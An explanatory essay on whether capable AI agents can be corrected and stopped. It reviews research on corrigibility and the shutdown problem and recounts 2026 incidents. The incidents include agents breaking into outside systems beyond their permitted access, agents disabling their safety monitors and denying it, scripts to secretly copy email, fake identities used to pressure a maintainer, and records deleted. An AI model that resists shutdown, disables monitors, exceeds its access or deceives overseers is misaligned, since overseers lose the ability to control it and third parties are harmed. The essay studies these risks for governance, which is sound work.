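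A supervisor who sets goals also doesn't have to match every action. A householder sets the thermostat to 20 degrees, and the thermostat responds to each draught. Similarly, the council can change the income limit once and leave the agents to apply it to thousands of different claims. The claims are still just as varied, but the agents handle most of that variety.

The council still needs enough responses to cover the ways the agents might get the goal wrong. If these are few and officials can recognise them, a small office may be able to direct a very capable system. If the agents can misread the goal in 64 ways that each need a different correction, the law applies again at this higher level. Delegation therefore makes control easier only to the extent that the agents pursue the goal.

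### The price of agreement

Telling a system what people want also takes time. Nayebi (2026) asks how much people and AI systems must communicate before they agree, in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, which first appeared in 2025 as *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*. Alignment here means alignment with whoever takes part.

In the model, each participant, human or AI, starts with beliefs about the situation and estimates how well it meets each of several objectives. They exchange messages and update their beliefs until their estimates are close enough, with high probability. Nayebi makes this as easy as possible by assuming that everyone is honest and perfectly rational, and has unlimited computing power. Even so, in the worst case they need at least

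bits = constant × objectives × participants² × log(1 ÷ tolerance)

A bit is one yes-or-no answer. The logarithm arises because each further answer can at most double the number of cases people can tell apart. Six answers distinguish only 64 cases, so telling 100 possible values apart takes seven. In the worst case, nothing the participants learn about one objective helps with another, so the number of bits needed grows in proportion to the number of objectives. It also grows with the square of the number of participants, because every pair has to agree.

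With 10 objectives, 5 participants, a tolerance of 0.01 and a constant of 1, this comes to about 10 × 25 × 7 = 1,750 bits. A person who answered one yes-or-no question per second would need about half an hour. So the general bound is no obstacle to a city with a short list of goals, though it would be for anyone who tried to include every value of every resident.

Nayebi gets a much larger bound for methods in which each message shifts beliefs only gradually and the participants first work out a shared starting point. This bound also grows with the number of possible situations and with how far apart the participants' beliefs are initially. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe a claim, there are about a billion possible claims. With an initial distance of 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the bound rises to about 134 billion bits, or more than 4,000 years of yes-or-no answers at one per second.

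This is still a worst case, in which knowing the right way to treat one claim doesn't help with the next. A real rent rule, such as "Refuse anyone who earns more than the limit", settles millions of possible claims. Nayebi agrees that people can reduce the work required by exploiting structure and choosing fewer objectives, and he proves that agreement is always achievable in his model.

Participants with limited computing power face another problem, because they learn by sampling. If their beliefs differ about only one in a million situations, they may need about a million samples to notice. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is inevitable somewhere in a large enough space of situations, which is another reason for overseers to concentrate on the riskiest situations.

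For two participants with limited computing power who must agree loosely on a single task, he calculates that one method has an upper bound of far more steps than there are atoms in the universe. This shows that the method would be hopeless in practice, but it doesn't show that every method would be.

### Proofs and the world outside them

All of these results are about mathematical models. Turing's machines have unlimited memory, Ashby's regulator has a fixed table of outcomes, and Nayebi's participants never lie. The conclusions hold for real systems only as far as those systems fit these descriptions.

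Proposals for provably safe AI have the same limitation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proposal doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because the proof only has to cover one system that people designed with a proof in mind.

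The city might obtain a proof that every tenant with a complete file gets a decision within ten days. If the world model assumes that the post arrives, the proof guarantees little during a postal strike, even if every step is correct. Engineers can add strikes to the model, but they can't add everything. This problem is small for a payment program, which interacts mostly with other programs, but very large for a ten-year housing plan, because a good model would have to predict how landlords and tenants will behave. Time limits on the agent don't help much either, because its decisions have effects long after it stops running.

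A proof can still be valuable if people test the world model. Officials could compare the model's predictions with what happens each month and suspend the agents when the two diverge. They would be relying partly on a proof and partly on ordinary observation.

The theorems rule out a single test that correctly certifies every AI system as safe or unsafe, so a supplier can't honestly offer the city one. It could offer a test for a particular kind of agent. The city should then ask which safe agents the test rejects, how far into the future its results apply, and which assumptions about the world it depends on. The theorems don't settle whether anyone can build very capable systems that pass such a test, or whether companies would accept the extra cost when a competitor sells an unchecked agent for less.

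## Would a capable system accept correction?

If the city finds that its agents are closing files they shouldn't, officials need to change the agents or switch them off. With most of today's systems, this only takes the right password. A more capable system might be able to interfere, for example by copying itself to another server or persuading an official to delay. Whether it would interfere depends on how people designed and trained it.

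In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues proposed that a corrigible system should tolerate or assist people's attempts to alter it or turn it off, and shouldn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also tend to repair safety measures, such as a broken shutdown button, and remain correctable as it changes. Most of the theory since then is about shutdown, which is the easiest part to model.

### Why a system might avoid shutdown

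A robot that fetches coffee has a reason to protect itself even without a survival instinct, because, as Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Almost any goal gives a system a similar reason to avoid being shut down or corrected. If the agents' goal is to decide every claim within ten days and officials want to change it to accuracy, the agents will meet fewer deadlines after the change, so the correction is a setback for their current goal.

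This argument assumes that the system takes possible shutdown into account, can do something about it and plans far enough ahead for shutdown to matter. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which can't prevent people from shutting it down and apparently has no information that they could.

Having a reason to resist also doesn't make resistance likely. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, by Krakovna and Kramar (2023), tries to prove that it can be likely. The proof starts with any reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) that fits the system's training and favours shutdown in some new situation. It then swaps the score for being shut down with the score for another state that the system can keep returning to. The new function fits the training equally well, because neither state came up in training,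 but it favours carrying on if the system gives enough weight to the future. With nine such states, every function that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that don't. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, the system has at most a one in ten chance of favouring shutdown.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if albino snakes never came up in training. It may similarly apply what it has learned about honouring requests to new situations. Thorstad also points out that a system can have several goals. Self-preservation may help with one but conflict with another, such as respect for what people want, so the argument needs further assumptions about which goals carry more weight.

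Recent tests don't settle whether a capable system would accept correction. Some leading models continued with a task after being told that the next step would shut them down, but clearer instructions removed most of this behaviour. Thorstad considers the results weak evidence about catastrophes, partly because the most thorough study used a harmless task.

He asks whether AI systems would resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Control over the machines also requires that they accept correction when less is at stake. An agent might stop at once if somebody warned it of a disaster, yet still work around an official who wanted to change the income limit.

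### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to study whether a system could have a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. A robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, a person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

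Suppose an agent in the benefits office could merge two application forms into one. The change is worth +10 if it helps applicants and −10 if it confuses them, and switching off is worth 0. The agent believes the change will help with probability p. The expected value of acting at once is then 10p − 10(1 − p), or 10(2p − 1).

An official who always judges correctly would allow the change if it helps and stop it if it doesn't, so waiting would be worth 10p. If the agent has any doubt, that is better than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

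Real officials make mistakes. If this one errs with probability e, she allows a helpful change with probability 1 − e and a harmful one with probability e:

value of deferring = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

Deferring beats acting only if p − e > 2p − 1, or e < 1 − p. The agent therefore defers only to someone whose error rate, e, is lower than 1 − p, its own estimate of the chance that it is wrong.

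| Agent's confidence that the change helps | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to an official who errs 20% of the time | Human error the agent tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 4 | less than 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 6 | less than 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 7.5 | less than 5% |

The official is equally good in all three rows, but the agent has a reason to wait for her in the first and to bypass her in the last. Deference that comes from uncertainty weakens as the system becomes surer than its supervisor. (If the agent thinks the change is more likely to do harm, its best alternative is to switch itself off, and it defers only if e is less than p.)

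Bypassing the official would be reasonable if the agent really were right 95 per cent of the time. But if it is overconfident and is right only 60 per cent of the time, it still acts at once and gets an average of 2, when waiting would have given 4. Its overconfidence therefore makes it hardest to correct when correction would help most.

In the paper's own model, people err mostly when little is at stake, which is kinder to them than a fixed error rate. The robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve, and its incentive to defer is

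variance of the belief × sensitivity of the person's choice − size of the expected value × chance that the person overrules the robot

Sensitivity means how strongly the person's decision depends on what the action is really worth to her. If she pressed the switch at random, sensitivity would be zero and the robot would gain nothing by waiting. The variance shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, so again it has less reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say the car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. That seems right, but most officials might look much like toddlers compared with a far more capable system.

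### Russell's case for uncertainty

Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, has turned its main idea into a general proposal. He proposes that people build machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are, instead of giving machines fixed objectives. An attempt to switch such a machine off then gives it evidence that it was about to do something people don't want. In a 2022 article quoted by Mohseni, Russell argues that such a machine "will defer to human control actions".

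The proposal handles incomplete instructions better than a fixed goal does. If the council leaves something out and an official objects, an agent of Russell's kind treats the objection as information about what was missing, whereas an agent with a fixed goal treats it as an obstacle. Russell's agent also has a reason to ask before acting. Because human preferences are complicated and change over time, it may never become certain about all of them.

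A system can bypass an official if it is sure enough about the action it is considering, even if it is unsure about other things people want. Designers can't solve this by making the system permanently unsure, because a system with no idea what people want can't choose anything useful to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty reduces a system's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from, which is a problem for a proposal meant for very capable systems.

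They also mention a limitation of their model, which is that the robot can learn more only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources of information could disable the off switch, find out more and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a 2024 paper, adds that when the person and the AI each have private information, telling the person more can make the AI defer either more or less.

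A more practical objection is that developers may not know how to produce this kind of uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that real systems usually act as if their goals are settled. It also describes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's rival view that training could make corrigibility stable by rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance. Neither view has been proved.

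Even a system that works as Russell intends has to learn from somebody's behaviour. If the finance director switches off an agent that has started approving more claims, the agent learns something about what she wants, but perhaps little about what the tenants want. A system aligned with people in general could conclude that it should ignore her.

### Paying the system to stop

Another approach makes deference independent of the system's confidence. Soares and colleagues studied utility indifference, which adjusts a system's goal so that it scores equally well whether or not anyone shuts it down. Suppose an agent expects to score 8 if it continues and 0 if it stops. Adding 8 to the score for stopping removes its reason to block the shutdown button.

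Utility indifference also removes the agent's reason to keep the button working. If a wire comes loose and mending it would reduce the agent's utility by 0.1, the agent does better to leave it loose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the 2015 result as a robot that is, at best, indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. According to Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, utility indifference also fails to ensure that the system is honest or that any new systems it builds will accept shutdown.

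*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds a small bonus for accepting shutdown. An agent moving around a simple grid predicts how much reward it would collect if it rejected a shutdown signal. It then receives that amount whether it accepts or rejects the signal, plus 8 points for accepting. In two tests it accepted shutdown in 89 and 92 per cent of runs, which is about as often as possible, since the signal appeared only 90 per cent of the time. The agent was trained to consider only its immediate reward, so it had little reason to cause the signal to collect the bonus. It is much harder to say whether this would work outside a grid.

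### Why exact indifference is rare

Thornley proved three theorems about systems that can influence their own shutdown button. He uses "preference" to mean a pattern in how a system acts, so the theorems don't depend on whether the system experiences anything.

The first theorem is, roughly, that a system which prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and a system with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. The second is that a system that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The third is that the more patient a system is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence whether the button is pressed later. This is worrying because a city would want patient agents for long projects such as a housing plan.

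Thorstad questions one of the theorems' seemingly harmless conditions. Thornley assumes that a system cares about what happens after it interferes with the button but not about the interference itself. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A system might likewise prefer to continue in general but prefer to stop when asked. The request could also change its estimate of what will happen if it carries on.

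This is a good reply if the system already gives weight to human requests. Thornley worries that training may not reliably produce such a system, because what counts as resisting shutdown depends on complicated human preferences. An agent that avoids early shutdown by satisfying its user is doing its job, but manipulating the user to avoid it would count as resistance. So he looks for a simpler property that could protect people even if the system's other goals are wrong.

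### No preference about when to stop

The theorems assume that a system's preferences are complete, which means that if it has no preference between two options, slightly improving either one will make the system prefer that option. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes dropping this assumption. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens until the system shuts down.

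Incomplete preferences are ordinary. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. The chips improve the mint, but not enough to make the person prefer it to pistachio. A POST agent has no preference between a short run and a long one, however much either is improved.

Suppose an agent's only goal is to make paperclips, and people are equally likely to switch it off tonight, after it has made 10, or in a week, after it has made 100. By giving up one paperclip's worth of work to tamper with the switch, it can raise the chance of running for the full week to 90 per cent.

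| | If it stops tonight | If it runs for a week | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| Tamper with the switch | 9 | 99 | 90 |

An ordinary maximiser chooses by the last column, so it tampers. A POST agent that also meets Thornley's other conditions ignores the probabilities of the different lengths. Tampering would leave it with one fewer paperclip in either case, so it leaves the switch alone. It does so even though its goal is worthless to people and it may be completely certain about that goal. The argument requires resistance to leave the agent with less of what it wants, but in practice it nearly always would.

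To train such agents, developers give them less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, and prevent them from remembering which lengths they chose before. Thorstad, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) report near-perfect results with this method, again in simple grids.

A common worry about incomplete preferences is that they lead to bad trades. Someone could swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up worse off. An agent that made such trades often enough might complete its preferences to avoid them. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid them by making a plan and sticking to it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* also disputes John Wentworth and David Lorell's claim that agents with incomplete preferences must choose strategies that are worse than an alternative whatever happens.

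The more serious problem is that a longer run is sometimes better for everyone. Suppose a system can collect 1 coin in a short run, or press a button to extend the run and collect 9. If it chooses each length half the time, it averages 5 coins, while an ordinary system gets 9. Thorstad compares the first system to a tax dodger who reasons that he'll be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that paying affects whether he goes. An agent in the benefits office might similarly neglect a backup that would keep it running through a busy weekend.

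Companies may not accept this loss of performance if a competitor's agent does better. Thornley calls his proposal a third line of defence, behind full alignment and a trained aversion to resisting shutdown. The proposal also covers only part of corrigibility. A POST agent lets people turn it off, but won't necessarily accept a new goal or repair its own safety measures.

### Putting obedience first

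Nayebi's proposal covers more of what Soares and colleagues asked for. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* first shows that no single reward score can guarantee corrigibility in every situation in which a system can shut itself down, tamper with its own rewards or reach disasters that the score counts as good. Nayebi therefore splits the goal into five parts, in order of priority:

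1. Wait for the person's decision.
2. Keep the off switch usable.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid effects that remove future options.
5. Do the task well.

The first four parts carry enough weight that success at the task can't outweigh them. In the earlier example, merging the forms was worth at most 10. Suppose the system also gets 11 points for waiting and loses 11 for acting without permission. When it is 95 per cent sure and the official errs 20 per cent of the time, waiting is now worth 11 + 7.5 = 18.5, and acting is worth −11 + 9 = −2. Waiting would still be worth more if the system were completely certain and the official were always wrong.

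This makes the system defer to people, which uncertainty alone couldn't do, but the system also waits when the official is about to make a mistake. And if the agents wait for approval of all 10,000 actions a day, the city again needs 500 hours of checking. Officials would have to decide which actions need permission, and they could get this wrong too.

Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent. A system can wait for human approval of every decision and still do harm, because people may approve the wrong things. His guarantee that people benefit on average needs two further assumptions. The first is that the person always switches the system off when her information suggests that this is better, which is hard for a tired reviewer. The second is that shutting down isn't harmful on average, which may no longer be true once a city's last caseworker has left.

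The proofs also allow for a system that has learned the five parts imperfectly. In the one-step version, the chance of failure is at most proportional to the errors in the system's learning and planning. But the learning error is the largest in any possible situation, not the average, so a system could have learned the right priorities almost everywhere and still lose the guarantee because of one kind of case its training didn't cover. Nayebi accepts that data coverage and generalisation remain the main challenge.

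### Caring enough to accept correction

In Mohseni's model, people with no leverage over an AI must rely on its alignment with people in general to be able to correct it, even if its goals are easily satisfied. Mohseni counts a binding constraint inside an AI as a form of alignment. On this view, Thornley's and Nayebi's designs would supply some of the alignment that people need, even though neither relies on the system's concern for human welfare to make it accept shutdown. Developers still have to get these designs into the system and check that they are there. Mohseni recommends building such commitments while people can still halt the move to more independent AI, because later the system's bargaining power would shape the terms. For the city, that means testing whether its agents accept a changed income limit while it still has caseworkers who could take over if the agents don't.

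## Can people stop a system that is already in use?

Even an AI agent that would accept shutdown keeps working until somebody shuts it down. To do that in time, people have to notice that something is wrong while they can still prevent the harm, have a way to stop the agent, and be willing to do without it. There is now some evidence about each of these conditions, because in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute all dealt with agents that did things nobody had asked for.

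### How long it took to notice

The best documented case is the intrusion at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software weaknesses, and some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a dated timeline. A few weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs that case from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

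The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The last case in the table comes from Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, which reports that in September an agent in an OpenAI training run reached a public chatbot despite limits on its internet access.

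| Incident | When the agents acted | Who noticed, and when | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June (Australian time) | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, in the week of 13 July; OpenAI, on 19 July | Hugging Face shut the agents out and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI began stopping its tests on 19 July |
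| AISI's 122 runs | 25 to 28 July | AISI, on 28 July | AISI ended all runs within an hour of the alert |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | An automated monitor, after about 15 minutes | OpenAI stopped the run after about two and a half hours |

OpenAI found the Medicare breach too late to stop it, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing billions of old runs. It took another 29 days to tell Australia, and its email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The government's systems had not detected the breach. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also look into why.

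In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed the first signs of the Hugging Face incident when it saw an agent using a shared message board and getting internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. But the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. Their staff rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. For about seven weeks, OpenAI had information that might have prevented the intrusion, but it didn't reach the people who could have acted on it.

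OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved these monitors using what it learned from the investigation, and no monitor had that advantage in July. Monitors may also have less reasoning to read in future, since GPT-6 Astra writes down less of it than its predecessor.

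Other cases took even longer to become public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki, and that OpenAI then admitted it had not disclosed the episode. Later in September the company disclosed six more incidents. It had discovered some of them as early as 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and expects to spend months searching about 50 petabytes of data for more such activity.

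NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports that on 3 and 6 October, agents doing coding jobs inside OpenAI switched off or removed tools meant to detect misbehaviour, and that one of them then denied it. OpenAI doesn't know yet whether they were simply overzealous in following instructions. On 18 November, according to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed that another agent working inside the company had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them.

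The October cases are a reason to look for evidence that an agent can't change. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion piece about military systems, recommends protected records from the systems that grant permissions and carry out actions. In the benefits office, officials could compare the agents' own log with the bank's record of payments. The piece also distinguishes evidence that control has failed from a lack of evidence either way, which leaves control unverified. If the log is missing, the piece recommends reducing the agents' permissions. Many organisations would probably carry on instead, because nobody could prove that anything was wrong.

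### Harm and missing safeguards

The damage in these cases was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models. The Medicare portal held only aggregated statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Anthropic's incidents were worse in one respect, because they included damage that switching off the agent would not undo. The Hindustan Times reports that during a test with an accidental internet connection, one of Anthropic's models downloaded user data from a real business and deleted records there.

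Testers had removed safeguards in most of these tests to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI (2026) had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. AISI had done the same and given the agents open internet access. In some of its runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The Medicare agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

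So the incidents are a poor guide to how often an agent in an ordinary office would do such things. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test more than a hundredfold. But the October cases happened during coding work, and Eurasia Review mentions that several incidents Anthropic disclosed on 9 October occurred in regular use. Safeguards evidently help a lot, but somebody still needs to be able to stop the agent.

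The damage in AISI's case was limited partly by luck in who the agents met. In the most serious attempt, they tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer who had to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI thinks the margin was narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The code might have been approved if the agents had been more persuasive or the maintainer had had 50 other requests that day.

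### From the alert to the stop

Hugging Face could lock the agents out but couldn't switch them off, because they were running on OpenAI's computers. They kept running, turned to OpenAI's internal networks, and had gained administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July. Only OpenAI could end the runs, and at first it didn't know that its agents were responsible for the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

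Since the incident, OpenAI has expected staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitors are designed to raise the alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), so an hour could pass between detection and the pause.

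Stopping the run on 20 September took longer. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitor raised it, but the run continued for more than two hours. OpenAI found that its monitoring had underrated the severity of some similar cases. Staff had also sometimes assumed that an agent had never got outside because it hadn't found the information it was looking for. OpenAI has since revised its procedures for intervening.

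Whether two and a half hours is fast enough depends on what the agent is doing. If the agents in the larger city, which take 10,000 actions a day, work around the clock, they take about 1,000 actions in two and a half hours and 540,000 in the 54 days that the Medicare breach went unnoticed. Eurasia Review proposes timing the whole response, including detecting the problem, deciding what to do, delivering the order and confirming that it worked. If the harm is done before the response is finished, even a successful shutdown comes too late to prevent it.

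It is easy to forget to confirm that a system has stopped. The piece describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose main screen acknowledges an order to stop while a second agent, working on a task the first gave it, continues to redirect shipments. The city could have the same problem if it stopped its agents at noon but their payment orders were already waiting at the bank.

The city can also slow down the actions that would do the most damage. If it holds every payment above $5,000 for a day, officials who need two and a half hours can act in time. Software could trigger the shutdown instead of officials. OpenAI wants to build fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, which would save time, but false alarms would then cause needless shutdowns. The reviewers in the earlier example raised 508 alarms a day, of which 8 were real, so a system that shut down the office at every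 alarm would keep it closed almost all the time.

### What the switch depends on

Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project thinks the fear of uncontrollable machines rests on a misunderstanding. He argues that AI applications "have an on-off switch" because they run on machines that depend entirely on people for their objectives, energy, materials and code. He says greater intelligence wouldn't be enough to end that dependence. A machine would have to become something like a living thing, able to preserve and reproduce itself independently of human will.

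The incidents of 2026 support Mueller's point about dependence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed OpenAI's chips and electricity, and they stopped when OpenAI ended their runs. But they did things nobody had directed, even though they weren't alive, and for more than a week the off switch was useless because nobody at OpenAI knew to use it. Mueller might reply that this was human carelessness, much like a train accident. That is partly fair, because OpenAI had left safeguards off, but the switch is no more useful to the people harmed if the cause was carelessness.

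Governments could use the same dependence on a larger scale by controlling compute, the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms. Large data centres are hard to hide, inspectors can count chips, owners can refuse to let others use them, and very few companies can make the most advanced chips. A government can therefore find out who is training large systems, direct chips towards some uses, and enforce its rules by denying compute to anyone who breaks them.

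How quickly people can stop a system depends on who is trying to stop it. A cloud company can cut off a customer's access almost at once. A government that restricts exports can prevent a data centre from opening next year, but it can't recall chips it has already allowed a company to buy.

A faster method would be to build the switch into the chip. If a chip needed a digital licence that expired every 30 days, and the issuer refused to renew it, the chip would stop after 15 days on average, which is far too slow for agents that do their damage over a weekend. A licence that expired every hour would be fast enough, but then a fault at the issuer could stop the chips in every hospital that relied on them. Verification means that a chip reports where it is or roughly what work it has done. This could show the issuer which licences to refuse, but it wouldn't stop a chip by itself. Either method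 works only if owners can't tamper with the chips, and neither helps with older chips that lack the feature. Licensing would also give the issuer a good deal of power over everybody else.

### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion and barred its researchers from using it. That could work because the model was internal and, as far as anyone knows, no copy had left the company. A trained model is a file of numbers, known as its weights, and deleting the original file doesn't affect any copies.

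Many developers publish their models' weights on purpose. When Hugging Face analysed the attack, it first tried commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked its requests. So it ran GLM-5.2, an openly released model, on its own computers. No supplier could have switched that model off, which helped Hugging Face but would help an attacker just as much.

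Controlling compute is less useful for stopping a system already in use, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure claimed that four small desktop AI computers are enough to run GLM-5.2 for this kind of analysis. Even if that estimate is too low, inspectors looking for warehouse-sized data centres won't find a model running in a back office. They have a much better chance of preventing the next large training run than of withdrawing a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

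Laws can apply in places where a government's own inspectors can't go, but they take longer to work. The European Union's AI Act covers companies that offer AI systems on the European market, wherever they are based. National authorities and an EU office share its enforcement. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators lack suitable tools to oversee AI agents and intervene in their actions. A regulator in Brussels might fine a company on another continent but still need the local police to get a computer there switched off.

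Mueller advises readers to look for the people behind the machine. This is good advice for copied models too, because someone still has to pay for the electricity they run on. But the dependence Mueller describes is only on some people. Those who can shut the system down may want it to keep running, and they may not be the people it endangers.

### When nobody wants to press it

An official with a working switch has to compare the cost of using it with the harm it would prevent. She gains by stopping the agents if the chance that an alarm is real is higher than

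break-even chance = cost of stopping ÷ harm prevented if the alarm is real

Suppose a real fault would do $1 million of damage. While caseworkers can take over, a day without the agents costs the city $10,000, so it should stop them if the alarm has more than a 1 per cent chance of being real. Once the caseworkers have left, a day without the agents leads to missed rents and evictions that cost $400,000, so the chance has to be above 40 per cent. In the earlier example, fewer than 2 per cent of the alarms were real. The city should act on such an alarm if it still has caseworkers but keep the agents running if it doesn't, even though the agents and the alarm are the same.

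The outage of July 2024 gives an idea of how much disruption can follow when systems in use suddenly stop. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

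The outage shows how a company can depend on a program that most of its staff have never heard of, and why anyone who had to stop such a program deliberately would want to be very sure before doing so. But it was an accident, caused by an ordinary software fault that had nothing to do with AI agents. A planned shutdown could be less disruptive, perhaps going one department at a time.

Rules that only require a switch don't deal with this problem. The Reserve Bank of India's draft guidance of June 2026 calls for banks to be able to override, suspend or deactivate their models, including through a kill switch, the Hindustan Times reports. A bank could install one and find on payday that using it would be too disruptive. Eurasia Review therefore suggests that operators practise doing essential work without the AI. The city could turn off its agents for one announced day a month and let caseworkers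 decide the claims. Service would be slower and the city would need more staff, but an emergency stop would be less disruptive, and the city would learn how much disruption to expect.

### Pauses and restarts

Companies can at least stop their own work when they have a strong enough reason. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security and alignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that new monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI says it won't pass this cost on to customers. OpenAI accepted the delay and expense while its competitors were still training.

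But hardly anyone outside OpenAI depended on those training runs. The company's products stayed available throughout, so the pause is little evidence of whether it would withdraw a model that millions of people use at work. Stopping is easiest during training, just as the city can cancel its agents most easily before it lets the caseworkers go.

The pause was also short. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it restarted the largest run on 28 August. After the incident of 20 September, it again suspended training of its most advanced models. It doesn't plan to resume training the model involved and intends to start a new run with more safeguards. The disabled monitors show that by 3 October it had agents doing coding work inside the company.

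OpenAI arguably keeps restarting too early, but it has become faster at noticing problems. In July the agents had entered another company's systems days before OpenAI noticed, while in September a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes. OpenAI also slowed down twice, so the Hindustan Times is too harsh in this case when it complains that AI companies call for a slower pace and never seem to follow through. However, both times OpenAI slowed down after an incident and decided for itself when it was safe to continue.

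Anthropic's record is also mixed. In February it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In August Anthropic said that it didn't need to slow down, The Next Web reports. But at the end of that month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

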